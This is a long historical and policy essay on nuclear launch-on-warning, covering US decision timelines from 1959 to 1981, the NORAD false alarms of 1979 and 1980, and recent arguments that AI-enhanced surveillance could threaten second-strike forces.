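# Launch on warning as a hedge against AI-enabled disarming strikes

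## What launch on warning is and why AI has revived it

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. States consider it because a missile in a fixed silo is at a known location, where a sufficiently accurate warhead can destroy it. A state worried about this can make its missiles harder to destroy by hardening the silos, mounting the missiles on trucks or putting them on submarines, but these measures are expensive and take years. It can instead plan to fire the missiles sooner, which requires good sensors, fast communications and a leader prepared to decide within minutes. The danger is that a leader who believes a false warning will start a nuclear war by mistake.

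A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that the opponent cannot retaliate effectively. A state that could still inflict unacceptable damage after such an attack has a second-strike capability. Most strategists believe nuclear deterrence depends on this capability, because an attacker who expects ruinous retaliation gains nothing by going first. The traditional retaliation policy is ride-out, in which the state absorbs the attack and then retaliates with whatever survives. Ride-out depends on the state's survivable forces, meaning the weapons and command systems that can outlast a first strike.

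Launch on warning also differs from pre-emption. A state pre-empts on strategic warning, which is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack. A state that launches on warning waits for tactical warning, which is evidence that an attack is already on its way.

A second term, launch under attack, causes confusion. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified US records, traces the history of both terms. In 1979 American planners added a launch-under-attack option to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the national plan for nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added the term to their military dictionary and defined it, like launch on warning, as a launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact". Some commanders nonetheless meant something narrower by the newer term. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and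 critic of the posture, senior officers with advance authority to use nuclear weapons had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for massive destruction. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called that delayed response launch under attack.

The terms have never had settled meanings. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations and "launch on tactical warning" for a launch before them. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the US defense and state departments prefer "launch under attack", reasoning that several independent sensors would have established the attack. They find the label misleading because the missiles would leave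 before any warhead went off. The phrase does suggest a country already under bombardment, when its leader would have only sensor readings.

### From detection to launch

The American system is the best documented, and Hays describes how it would work today. Infrared satellites would first detect the intense heat of a missile's plume soon after ignition. Radars would then track the missile, but only once it had climbed above their horizon. The main early-warning radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, cover the shortest routes over the Arctic.

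Officers then have to work out from the sensor data whether the attack is real, how many missiles are coming, where they were launched and where they will land. Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) argued in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a formerly secret RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, that leaders would need to decide beforehand what kind of attack would justify considering a launch and how confident they had to be in the evidence. The size of the attack matters as much as whether it is real, because a handful of missiles cannot disarm a large nuclear power and so gives it little reason to hurry.

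If the evidence holds up, officials confer several times over secure lines, first to examine the warning data. A missile attack conference then connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. The president chooses from prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command center sends his decision as an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, over several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews in the missile fields authenticate the message and launch.

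Even after it leaves the silo, the missile is relatively fragile while its engines burn, and nuclear bursts over the silo area could wreck it on the way up. The chain therefore ends some minutes after launch, when the missile has climbed clear of the area.

### The thirty-minute budget

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the American silos. Builder and colleagues reported an estimate that, with modified procedures, Minuteman missiles (then the bulk of the American land-based force) could reach safe altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The last useful moment for an order is therefore about minute 23. The first American missile-warning radars, which came into service in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice, which puts radar confirmation at about minute 15. The sum is short:

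30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes

| Minutes after enemy launch | Event |
|---|---|
| Soon after 0 | Satellites detect the missile plumes |
| About 15 | Radar confirms the attack |
| 15 to 23 | Final assessment, conference, decision |
| 23 | Last moment for a launch order |
| 23 to 30 | Order goes out, crews launch, missiles climb clear |
| 30 | First warheads reach the silos |

The president gets only part of those eight minutes. Officers can start assessing the satellite data before the radar tracks arrive, but they still have to check the two against each other, reach the president wherever he is and explain what they know. If, for illustration, that takes five minutes, he has three left to choose. Decision time, in the strict sense, is the time left after detection and assessment and before the launch order must reach the missiles.

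The result depends heavily on how fast the crews work. A study by the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which the National Security Archive published, allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute the command, and another four for decoding messages and transmitting the order. On those figures the president would have to decide by minute 15 and would have no time left after the radars confirmed the attack. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, rejected the estimate. He put the time to launch at three minutes at most, which fits RAND's figure much better, and thought the 11-minute standard might date from the late 1960s.

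A shorter flight leaves too little time to launch on warning. Builder and colleagues concluded that warning could arrive in time to save Minuteman from land-based missiles but not from missiles fired at the silos by submarines closer in. Hays puts today's warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. With 15 minutes' warning, the seven-minute launch sequence alone takes up almost half the time.

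### Two kinds of sensor and no recall

The main technical safeguard against error is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must detect an attack before officials treat it as real. These are normally infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radar, which detects reflected radio waves. Sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite should therefore not affect the radar.

The appeal rests on simple arithmetic. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House defense analyst expected the new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Suppose that the radars do the same, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the two kinds of alarm are independent. A radar alarm then overlaps a satellite alarm only if the two start within ten minutes of each other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600. The chance of an overlap in a given year is about 1 in 26,000,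 and even an overlap would do no harm unless both sensors showed the same imaginary attack. The McDonnell Douglas analysts reasoned this way when they called the probability of matching false alarms "infinitesimal".

The assumption that satellite and radar alarms are unrelated is weak, because data from both pass through shared computers and displays before reaching the people who judge them. A fault there can cause a false alarm even though the sensors are separate, as when a training tape set off an American alert in 1979. In a crisis, operators may also read an ambiguous radar return as confirmation because a satellite has already alarmed them.

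Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning also leaves less time to decide what to do. A president willing to act on satellites alone would have up to 23 minutes for assessment and decision, compared with about eight for one who waits for radar. An official who wants to protect the missiles will therefore always be somewhat tempted to act on the first sensor. Hays suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, which is a sensible use of early evidence so long as nobody treats it as enough to launch.

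These minutes are so dangerous because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. A commander can send up bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back an hour later. The three main stages of the 1975 Minuteman III burned for just under three minutes in total, after which nobody on the ground could turn the missile around. Hays notes that current American land-based missiles also cannot be disabled after launch. Government planners had recognized the problem by about 1960. In a study for the National Security Council, which the National Security Archive reproduces, they doubted that US doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone, and judged it essential to avoid launching them on a false warning.

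### Why the idea has returned

For most of the nuclear age, a state with submarines at sea or missiles on trucks had good reason not to rush a launch, because an enemy could not find those weapons and they would survive to retaliate even if the silos were destroyed. Analysts writing in 2025 and 2026 argue that AI could make that survival less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes a scenario in which AI-enhanced surveillance reliably locates mobile launchers and submerged submarines, and states lose confidence in their ability to strike back. Su and colleagues find the same worry on several sides. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors threatened US submarines, and researchers at Tsinghua University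 in Beijing have written of Chinese and Russian fears for mobile launchers. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that by the mid-2030s automated engineering could make the necessary satellites, undersea drones and interceptors cheap enough for a state with a large AI lead to attempt a disarming strike.

Some of these writers expect frightened states to prepare to launch earlier. Su and colleagues list launch on warning among the postures that a state might adopt to preserve deterrence, and call it destabilizing. Pimpale predicts that major powers will "rely more heavily on launch on warning" once they believe that AI may make their deterrents less effective, possibly years before anyone has built the systems they fear. The evidence for this forecast is still thin. US officials believe that China may be moving towards launch on warning, but Su and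 colleagues point out that nobody has yet directly tied AI to the early-warning systems that such a posture depends on. The forecast is nonetheless plausible, because a government can change its launch plans much faster than it can build a fleet of submarines.

Whether such a government would be wise depends on how two risks compare. An attacker who thinks the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive has less reason to strike, and Builder and colleagues recorded the view that even without a declared policy, the possibility of an early launch would be an intolerable risk for Soviet planners. But in every year that the posture lasts, a leader might believe a false alarm and launch by mistake. If both kinds of failure would lead to nuclear wars of similar size, the posture makes a state safer only when it lowers the yearly probability of a disarming strike by more than it raises the yearly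 probability of a mistaken launch. Nobody can measure either change directly. The reduction must be small for a country whose submarines already guarantee retaliation, and the increase is probably larger in a crisis, when leaders are readier to believe that an attack is under way.

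## The United States, 1959–1981: launching early instead of protecting missiles

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, briefed the president on defense against missiles. He doubted that antiballistic missiles would be worth much and saw more promise in infrared sensors that could detect Soviet missiles at launch, because the United States could then fire its own before the Soviet warheads arrived. The equipment did not yet exist. According to *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified records (Burr, 2001), the science advisers were skeptical of MIDAS, the Air Force's proposed warning satellite, and preferred to mount the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft. American missiles still burned liquid fuel, and crews could need 15 minutes to ready one.

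Some officials objected that missiles able to survive an attack did not need to be launched quickly. In June 1960 NATO's supreme commander wanted missiles that could react within two to five minutes of a warning. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned why the commander needed instant reaction when he was also asking for survivable missiles. A month later, National Security Council planners objected to launching "irrecallable" missiles on warning and wanted a network of bomb alarms that would report actual nuclear hits. They did not object to launching bombers on warning. Under Positive Control, a system Eisenhower had approved in 1958, bombers would take off on warning and circle in the Arctic until they received an order to attack or go home.

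Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, at first described early launch as feasible. That November he told a senator that 15 minutes' warning would be enough to assess an attack, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts that crews could have fired the cumbersome Atlas so quickly, and McNamara did not want to use the capability anyway. According to a witness's later account, he was furious when General Bernard Schriever defended MIDAS because it would make launch on warning possible. McNamara said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. He eventually settled on 1,000. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

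### A capability without a doctrine

Hardened silos protected American missiles well only while Soviet missiles were inaccurate. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should fall. Builder and colleagues reported that American estimates of this radius for Soviet missiles in 1975 ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 feet, with projections as low as 600. They concluded that once the radius fell to about 1,000 feet, the strength of the silo and the size of the warhead would matter relatively little.

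Strategic Air Command planners also feared a "pindown", in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads high above the missile fields to keep Minuteman missiles in their silos until heavier land-based missiles arrived to destroy them. In 1968 the planners judged firing on warning to be the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", and hoped that better sensors would weaken the objections.

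The following year, opponents of missile defense proposed firing on warning as another way to save the silos. President Nixon's staff wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible", and they had good evidence: half of the initial reports from one of the warning radars were false. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also wrote against the idea that year. According to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, he thought it technically viable but feared what might follow a false alarm, or a small or accidental Soviet attack.

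Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was then on the delegation to the arms talks with Moscow, took a middle position in 1970. He thought the United States could fairly easily acquire the means to launch on "unambiguous" warning by the mid-1970s, and that this would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union. He did not necessarily want a doctrine of launching on warning. Sensors, communications and trained crews would give a president the option without committing him in advance to using it. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, replied that in a crisis the posture could lead either side to act hastily. Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the country into it.

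McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the government's arms control agency, calculated that submarine missiles on low trajectories could reach the silos in 10 to 12 minutes, but that the warning and command delays of the time would keep the first Minuteman from leaving until about minute 19. A complete pindown, however, would be difficult. The X-rays that would cripple a rising missile last for microseconds, so the attacker would have to keep exploding warheads over the missile fields. The study estimated that doing this for 20 minutes could take 600 submarine missiles fired from within 100 miles of the American coast. It added that Soviet planners were unlikely to know the American delays in detail, and so might fear an early launch that the United States could not carry out.

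Nixon told Congress in 1972 that he rejected "sole reliance" on launch on warning, which left room for some reliance. Three years later, Builder and colleagues compared the alternatives and reached much the same view as Brown. They thought further hardening would be a losing effort, the 1972 treaty with Moscow restricted missile defenses, and moving the whole force out of its silos would be very costly. They called launching early "probably the simplest and most cost-effective way" to frustrate an attack on the silos. They advised the Air Force to develop the means to do so, which they thought would be inexpensive. But they expected fierce opposition to a declared policy, because an accident could start a war, and they were unwilling to make the force's survival depend on "such an awesome commitment".

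They suggested that in a crisis a president could announce an emergency readiness to launch, as an extra step short of war. This advice is hard to defend because the announcement would come just when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm, and it would give the other side a reason to hurry.

President Ford's advisers debated launch on warning in December 1975. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, argued that Minuteman missiles alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties if launched on warning. Fred Iklé, director of the arms control agency, called the posture accident-prone and dangerous. Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that nobody launched without the president's authority. Such arrangements could stop a rogue officer, but not a president who gave a valid order because he believed a false warning. Most of those present preferred to leave Moscow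 unsure what the United States would do, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational. The Air Force also planned to fire a test Minuteman from California on a signal from a warning satellite, to make the capability credible. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled the demonstration, possibly because he thought it too controversial.

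### The 1978 study and the 1979 war plan

Brown became secretary of defense under President Carter, and in June 1978 his analysts sent him an interim report on modernizing the land-based missile force. One of its papers dealt with launch under attack. In the redacted version that the National Security Archive obtained, the analysts appear to have found that the United States already had a working capability, so they concentrated on how far to depend on it.

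They thought a credible capability might strengthen deterrence by leaving Soviet leaders very uncertain about what a first strike would achieve. Their objections to using it to save the missiles once an attack had begun were mostly about the president. He would have very little time, so he and every potential successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly beforehand. If communications with him failed, authority would have to pass quickly to someone who had survived and been briefed, which raised constitutional questions. Transferring launch authority within a minute or two would also create a new danger, because a broken telephone link could trigger the transfer.

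The analysts also objected on principle. A president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Faster communications could not answer this objection, because the analysts opposed basing a defense on such a decision at all. They concluded that launch under attack was "not a viable alternative for modernizing the ICBM force".

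A separate review of nuclear targeting, directed by Pentagon official Leon Sloss, was more favorable to the option. Sloss's team acknowledged the risk of accidental war and of forcing a president into a "use or lose" choice. They also found that planners had never chosen the land-based missiles' targets to meet any specific objective, and that striking those targets would kill so many people that Moscow would probably retaliate against American cities. They recommended a special option that would use only land-based missiles to strike a broad set of military and command targets while trying to spare civilians. The National Security Archive doubts that this would have saved many lives, because many of the targets were near cities.

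Brown told officials to carry out some of the team's recommendations promptly. The guidance described launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. The new option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982, and planners were to keep it out of the war plan until it fitted properly with the rest of the plan. An option using only Minuteman missiles nonetheless entered the plan on 1 October 1979.

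William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, wanted Brown to withdraw it. He thought American warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. The training-tape alert of 9 November came a few weeks later, and satellites and radars helped to disprove it. The incident partly supported Odom's view, because the system as a whole produced a convincing alarm even though the individual sensors performed better than he had feared.

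Odom also objected that the option aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, a set very different from the broad one that Sloss's team had proposed. Four years earlier, Builder and colleagues had thought that air bases, command centers and air defenses made better targets unless the United States had a good ability to destroy silos and knew which ones were already empty. A president who launched at empty silos would have wasted the missiles he had saved from destruction, while still provoking what Odom feared would be a major Soviet response.

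Odom's remaining objection was fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys others arriving after it. He warned that if the president fired Minuteman early and ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would wreck many of the later warheads. Builder and colleagues' figures for a Soviet attack on American silos support him. Warheads aimed at one silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, shock waves from neighboring explosions became a threat within 10 to 18 seconds, and some specialists believed that dust and debris could make the area unsafe for later warheads for 30 to 60 minutes.

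Odom's memorandum probably went no further than Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Strategic Air Command then persuaded Brown that Minuteman alone could not meet the war plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option. It had begun as a limited use of the most vulnerable weapons but became one of the plan's major attacks, so a president acting on sensor evidence could now commit submarine missiles that were in no danger.

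### Garwin and his critics

Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, made the public case for launch under attack in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80. He considered whether it could redress the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles, and he saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence. If the United States could launch the missiles in time, it would not need new silos, however accurate Soviet warheads became.

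Garwin assumed that the Soviet Union would do the same. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), he said he did not know how to build a force that could absorb a first strike and then destroy the other side's remaining missiles. The Americans would not know which silos were empty, and the Soviet Union would surely have made its remaining weapons ready to launch under attack. This supports Odom's complaint about the targets and weakens the military case for speed. If the enemy's silos will be empty by the time Minuteman arrives, most of the remaining targets, apart from bombers still on their runways, will be there the next day, and submarines can hit many of them then.

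Iklé continued his opposition in the *Washington Post* in June 1980, under the headline "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". Garwin's proposal made a deliberate Soviet attack less attractive, but Iklé was worried about a war that neither side had chosen, the concern Kissinger had not answered in 1975.

In *Launch under Attack* (1984), John Steinbruner, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, treated the pressure to adopt the posture as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. If he was right, launching early would not remove the cause, since each side would still be deploying accurate warheads that threatened the other's silos. It might also make the instability worse, because each government would then have to worry about the other's false alarms.

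### What launching early would cost

By 1980 the main alternative to launching early was the MX, a large new missile. The Carter administration planned to hide 200 of them by moving them among 4,600 shelters in the western deserts, 23 for each missile. The missiles would carry about 2,000 warheads in total. An attacker who could not tell which shelters were occupied would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying them all. The shelters were meant to make the Soviet Union use more warheads than it destroyed, even if every Soviet warhead worked.

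The U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) graded thirty ways to keep land-based missiles from being destroyed. Launch under attack scored best on price and timing, since it would add nothing to the cost of present operations and was available immediately. It scored worst for "extremely short decision timelines" and "catastrophic false alarm potential". *ICBM Basing Options* called it a good tactic to maintain but a poor strategy to depend on alone. It listed the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake as a negative feature under "operability", the one of its eleven criteria that covered whether the military could readily run the system.

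| Option | Cost | Earliest availability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack from existing silos | No addition to present operations | At once | Minutes to decide; false alarms |
| 200 MX missiles in 4,600 shelters | The standard for comparison | 1986 | Soviet Union could add warheads |
| MX on small submarines | Possibly similar to shelters | About 1992 | Small patrol area near the coast |

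The officials also examined a way to make early launch reversible. Larger missiles in existing silos would put warheads into orbit on warning, and commanders could later bring them down on Soviet targets or drop them in the sea. This would give commanders more time to decide, but Soviet leaders might mistake the launch for an attack, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit.

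Launching early did cost extra, contrary to the claim that it didn't. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, compared the main plans for basing missiles. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of that study, found that launch under attack was the only plan in which communications would be a major part of the cost. With shelters or submarines, most of the cost was in hiding the missiles. Launching early needed no hiding places, but the command system had to work within minutes and possibly while under attack.

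Even a slow radio link could carry a launch order, because 20 binary digits allow more than a million different messages. Warning data and conferences between leaders needed much more capacity, and the links that provided it were fragile. Landlines might not survive the first explosions. A nuclear burst high above the atmosphere could create an electric field of up to 50,000 volts per meter across large parts of the country, destroy unshielded electronics, and black out shortwave radio for hours. The analysts could count on aircraft and satellite links to survive an initial attack, but even satellites could be jammed or attacked directly. They believed that enough money would produce an acceptable system for each plan, though hardly one that could survive every contingency.

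Better sensors would cost still more. Medalia (1981) reports in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a guide for members of Congress, that the Senate added $31.2 million in May 1981 for a system that supporters said would improve the country's ability to launch on warning. Builder and colleagues had put the price of one deployed Minuteman III at about $11.5 million, so the same money would not have bought three more. It paid for only one part of a warning system, but it shows why the Congressional Research Service classed silo-based MX missiles with launch on warning among the "low cost alternatives".

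The cost of shelters was also open-ended, because the Soviet Union could respond by adding warheads. The Congressional Budget Office's study of the plan (1979) focused partly on such responses and their effect on the long-term budget. A smaller version, with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, would have cost less, but Medalia judged that it would survive a determined attack very poorly unless the country also built an elaborate missile defense.

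One clear advantage of launching early over the shelters was that it could be ready sooner. Medalia found only one other technically feasible way to protect the silos in the near term, called dust defense. Builder and colleagues had described a similar idea, in which the United States would explode its own nuclear weapons near its missile fields and let the debris wear away incoming warheads. One very large burst might shelter about seven silos after five minutes and 13 after ten. The timing would depend on reliable warning, so a false alarm could lead a president to set off nuclear weapons in the northern United States.

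### Three and a half minutes

In mid-1981 defense officials in the new Reagan administration examined whether the existing command system could support launch under attack. They considered a surprise attack and one while American forces were on high alert, and found poor prospects in both cases. In the alert case, only 3.5 minutes would pass between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command and communications systems. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The officials judged the probability of assured execution to be "extremely low".

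This was much worse than the roughly eight minutes a president might have had against land-based missiles alone. An attacker who could first destroy the means of ordering a launch did not need to reach the silos faster. Spending more on sensors would not solve the problem unless the command posts and radio links also survived. The National Security Archive identifies this weakness as an important motive for the Reagan administration's spending on command systems. The claim of "no addition to present operations" had left out that cost.

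The U.S. Department of Defense had already noticed a worse consequence. If the Soviet Union jammed or attacked the warning systems, a president might have to decide whether to launch because those systems had stopped working, without any sign of missiles in flight. A radar outage would then count as evidence of war, even though an ordinary breakdown can also cause one.

President Reagan set out his policy later that year in National Security Decision Directive 13. Carter's equivalent directive of 1980 had called for prepared options to launch vulnerable missiles on warning, but had not made launch on warning a policy. Reagan directed the United States not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but still to leave Soviet planners strongly uncertain about how it would respond. The launch-under-attack option stayed in the war plan.

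He treated bombers differently. Commanders could recall them, as under Positive Control, so they had to be ready to take off on warning that a Soviet nuclear attack had begun. A false warning would waste little beyond fuel and flying hours, though the launch could alarm an opponent who saw it.

### How much ambiguity buys

Brown, Scowcroft, Reagan and RAND's analysts believed the United States could gain much of the deterrent benefit of launch on warning without promising to do it. Some evidence supports them. In 1967 Alain Enthoven, an aide to McNamara, listed launch-on-warning tactics among the things Soviet leaders had to worry about, even though McNamara had reportedly sworn never to use them. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait under attack and that each would empty its silos. At the arms talks in 1970,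 General Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, suggested that American military manuals already assumed such a launch. Arbatov and Ogarkov had a motive to make Soviet missiles seem less threatening. But they also seem to have found an early American launch quite believable, nearly a decade before the option entered the war plan.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Medalia reported a common American belief that a Soviet first strike could destroy perhaps 90 percent of the land-based missiles. Of 1,000 missiles, then, 100 would survive if the United States waited, and all 1,000 would escape if it launched in time. If *p* is the probability that Soviet planners assign to a successful early launch, the number of missiles they should expect to face is:

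1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 + 900*p*

With *p* at 10 percent the answer is 190, which includes only a tenth of the 900 extra missiles that a certain launch would add. Ambiguity provides most of the deterrent effect of a certain launch only against an attacker who demands near-certainty of success. A planner who will strike only if he is 95 percent sure of catching the missiles in their silos is deterred once *p* passes 5 percent. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway may accept much worse odds.

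Cautious attackers are probably more common, but submarines already deter them. Ambiguity also depends on the opponent not finding the American system's weak points. Builder and colleagues warned that Moscow might know of any defects and so might not be deterred, and the 1981 findings showed that the defects were serious.

Ambiguity about launch on warning carries risks even when it deters. In principle, a president could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by privately deciding never to launch on warning, while letting Moscow believe otherwise. But the bluff needs real sensors, plans and practiced crews. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. A president who received a warning would be dealing with an organization that had prepared to launch quickly, whatever he had privately decided. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms talks,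 accepted in 1970 that Soviet uncertainty had some deterrent value. He still thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand American policy, and he tried to correct the misunderstanding.

### The policy since 1981

Later presidents criticized the posture but kept it. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War. Burr notes that since 1996 Congress had barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert, so Bush could not have changed the posture alone. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in nuclear planning, but the option remained.

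The arguments have changed little. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, critics Montoya and Kemp recalled a night in January 1984 when a computer fault made a Minuteman appear to be launching itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk. A reply, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, defended the uncertainty the option creates and argued that it would matter more if Russia built a much larger arsenal and could attack the silos with a smaller share of it.

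In September 2024, the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* that the posture's main advantage was its low cost. He added that this advantage still applied to Minuteman III and would carry over to Sentinel, its planned replacement, which is also silo-based. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, accused him of serious errors about policy, strategy and operations.

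The Biden administration said in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 that the United States kept the ability to launch during a nuclear attack, but did not rely on it for a credible response because its forces could withstand an initial attack. This position is close to what Brown proposed in 1970.

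## The North American warning failures of 1979 and 1980

A government that plans to launch on warning has to trust both the sensors that detect an attack and the computers that deliver the warning. In 1979 and 1980 American warning computers repeatedly displayed Soviet attacks that did not exist. The most convincing of these alarms came less than six weeks after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan.

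The computers belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the failures for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described four command posts that watched for an attack: NORAD, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center, and a backup in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which looked for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four. The other sensors, including the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which processed their data and sent the results to the other three posts.

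When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers conferred by telephone. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

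### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing software for its new computer system, known as 427M, on the same machines that handled live warnings. Its officials had asked for a separate test computer, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), they were told there was no money for one. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack passed from a test into the live warning display. As designed, the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

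Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) gave President Carter a detailed account later that month in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass missile raid, and the Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference. In less than a minute, officers at the command center and at Strategic Air Command noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the display. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

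The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different timings. The test data were on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to state its confidence that no attack was under way. Both figures could be right if NORAD made its formal statement after the people on the call had already reached that conclusion.

Accounts agree that fighters took off and that the president's airborne command post left without him. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a *New York Times* report that ten interceptors flew from three bases in the United States and Canada, and that missile bases went on a low-level alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) says the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody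 had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. He had an interest in playing the incident down, but he was writing a secret report to the president within two weeks of the event. Later writers may have taken the detail about bomber crews from the alarms of June 1980, when crews certainly did start their engines.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The National Security Archive later put the total on the screens at 1,400, which is compatible with Brown's figure of 200 if he counted only the submarine missiles.

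NORAD never fully explained how a simulated attack reached its live display. After four months of investigation, its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the precise failure, which involved a device called the message generator recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Wright gives the popular explanation, that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion, because software that was simulating an attack to test the 427M computers "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display.

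Brown was more confident. He told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast processed a simulated missile as a real one. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after a mistaken instruction from Colorado. A general was supervising each test, but advance coordination had not kept the test data out. Staff recognized the errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

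Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter on 14 November that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary about it. Senator Hart also asked NORAD about this, and officers told him they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, at a time when NATO was about to decide on new missiles for Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had reason to worry. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. The American reply nevertheless called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

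### Brzezinski's night-time call

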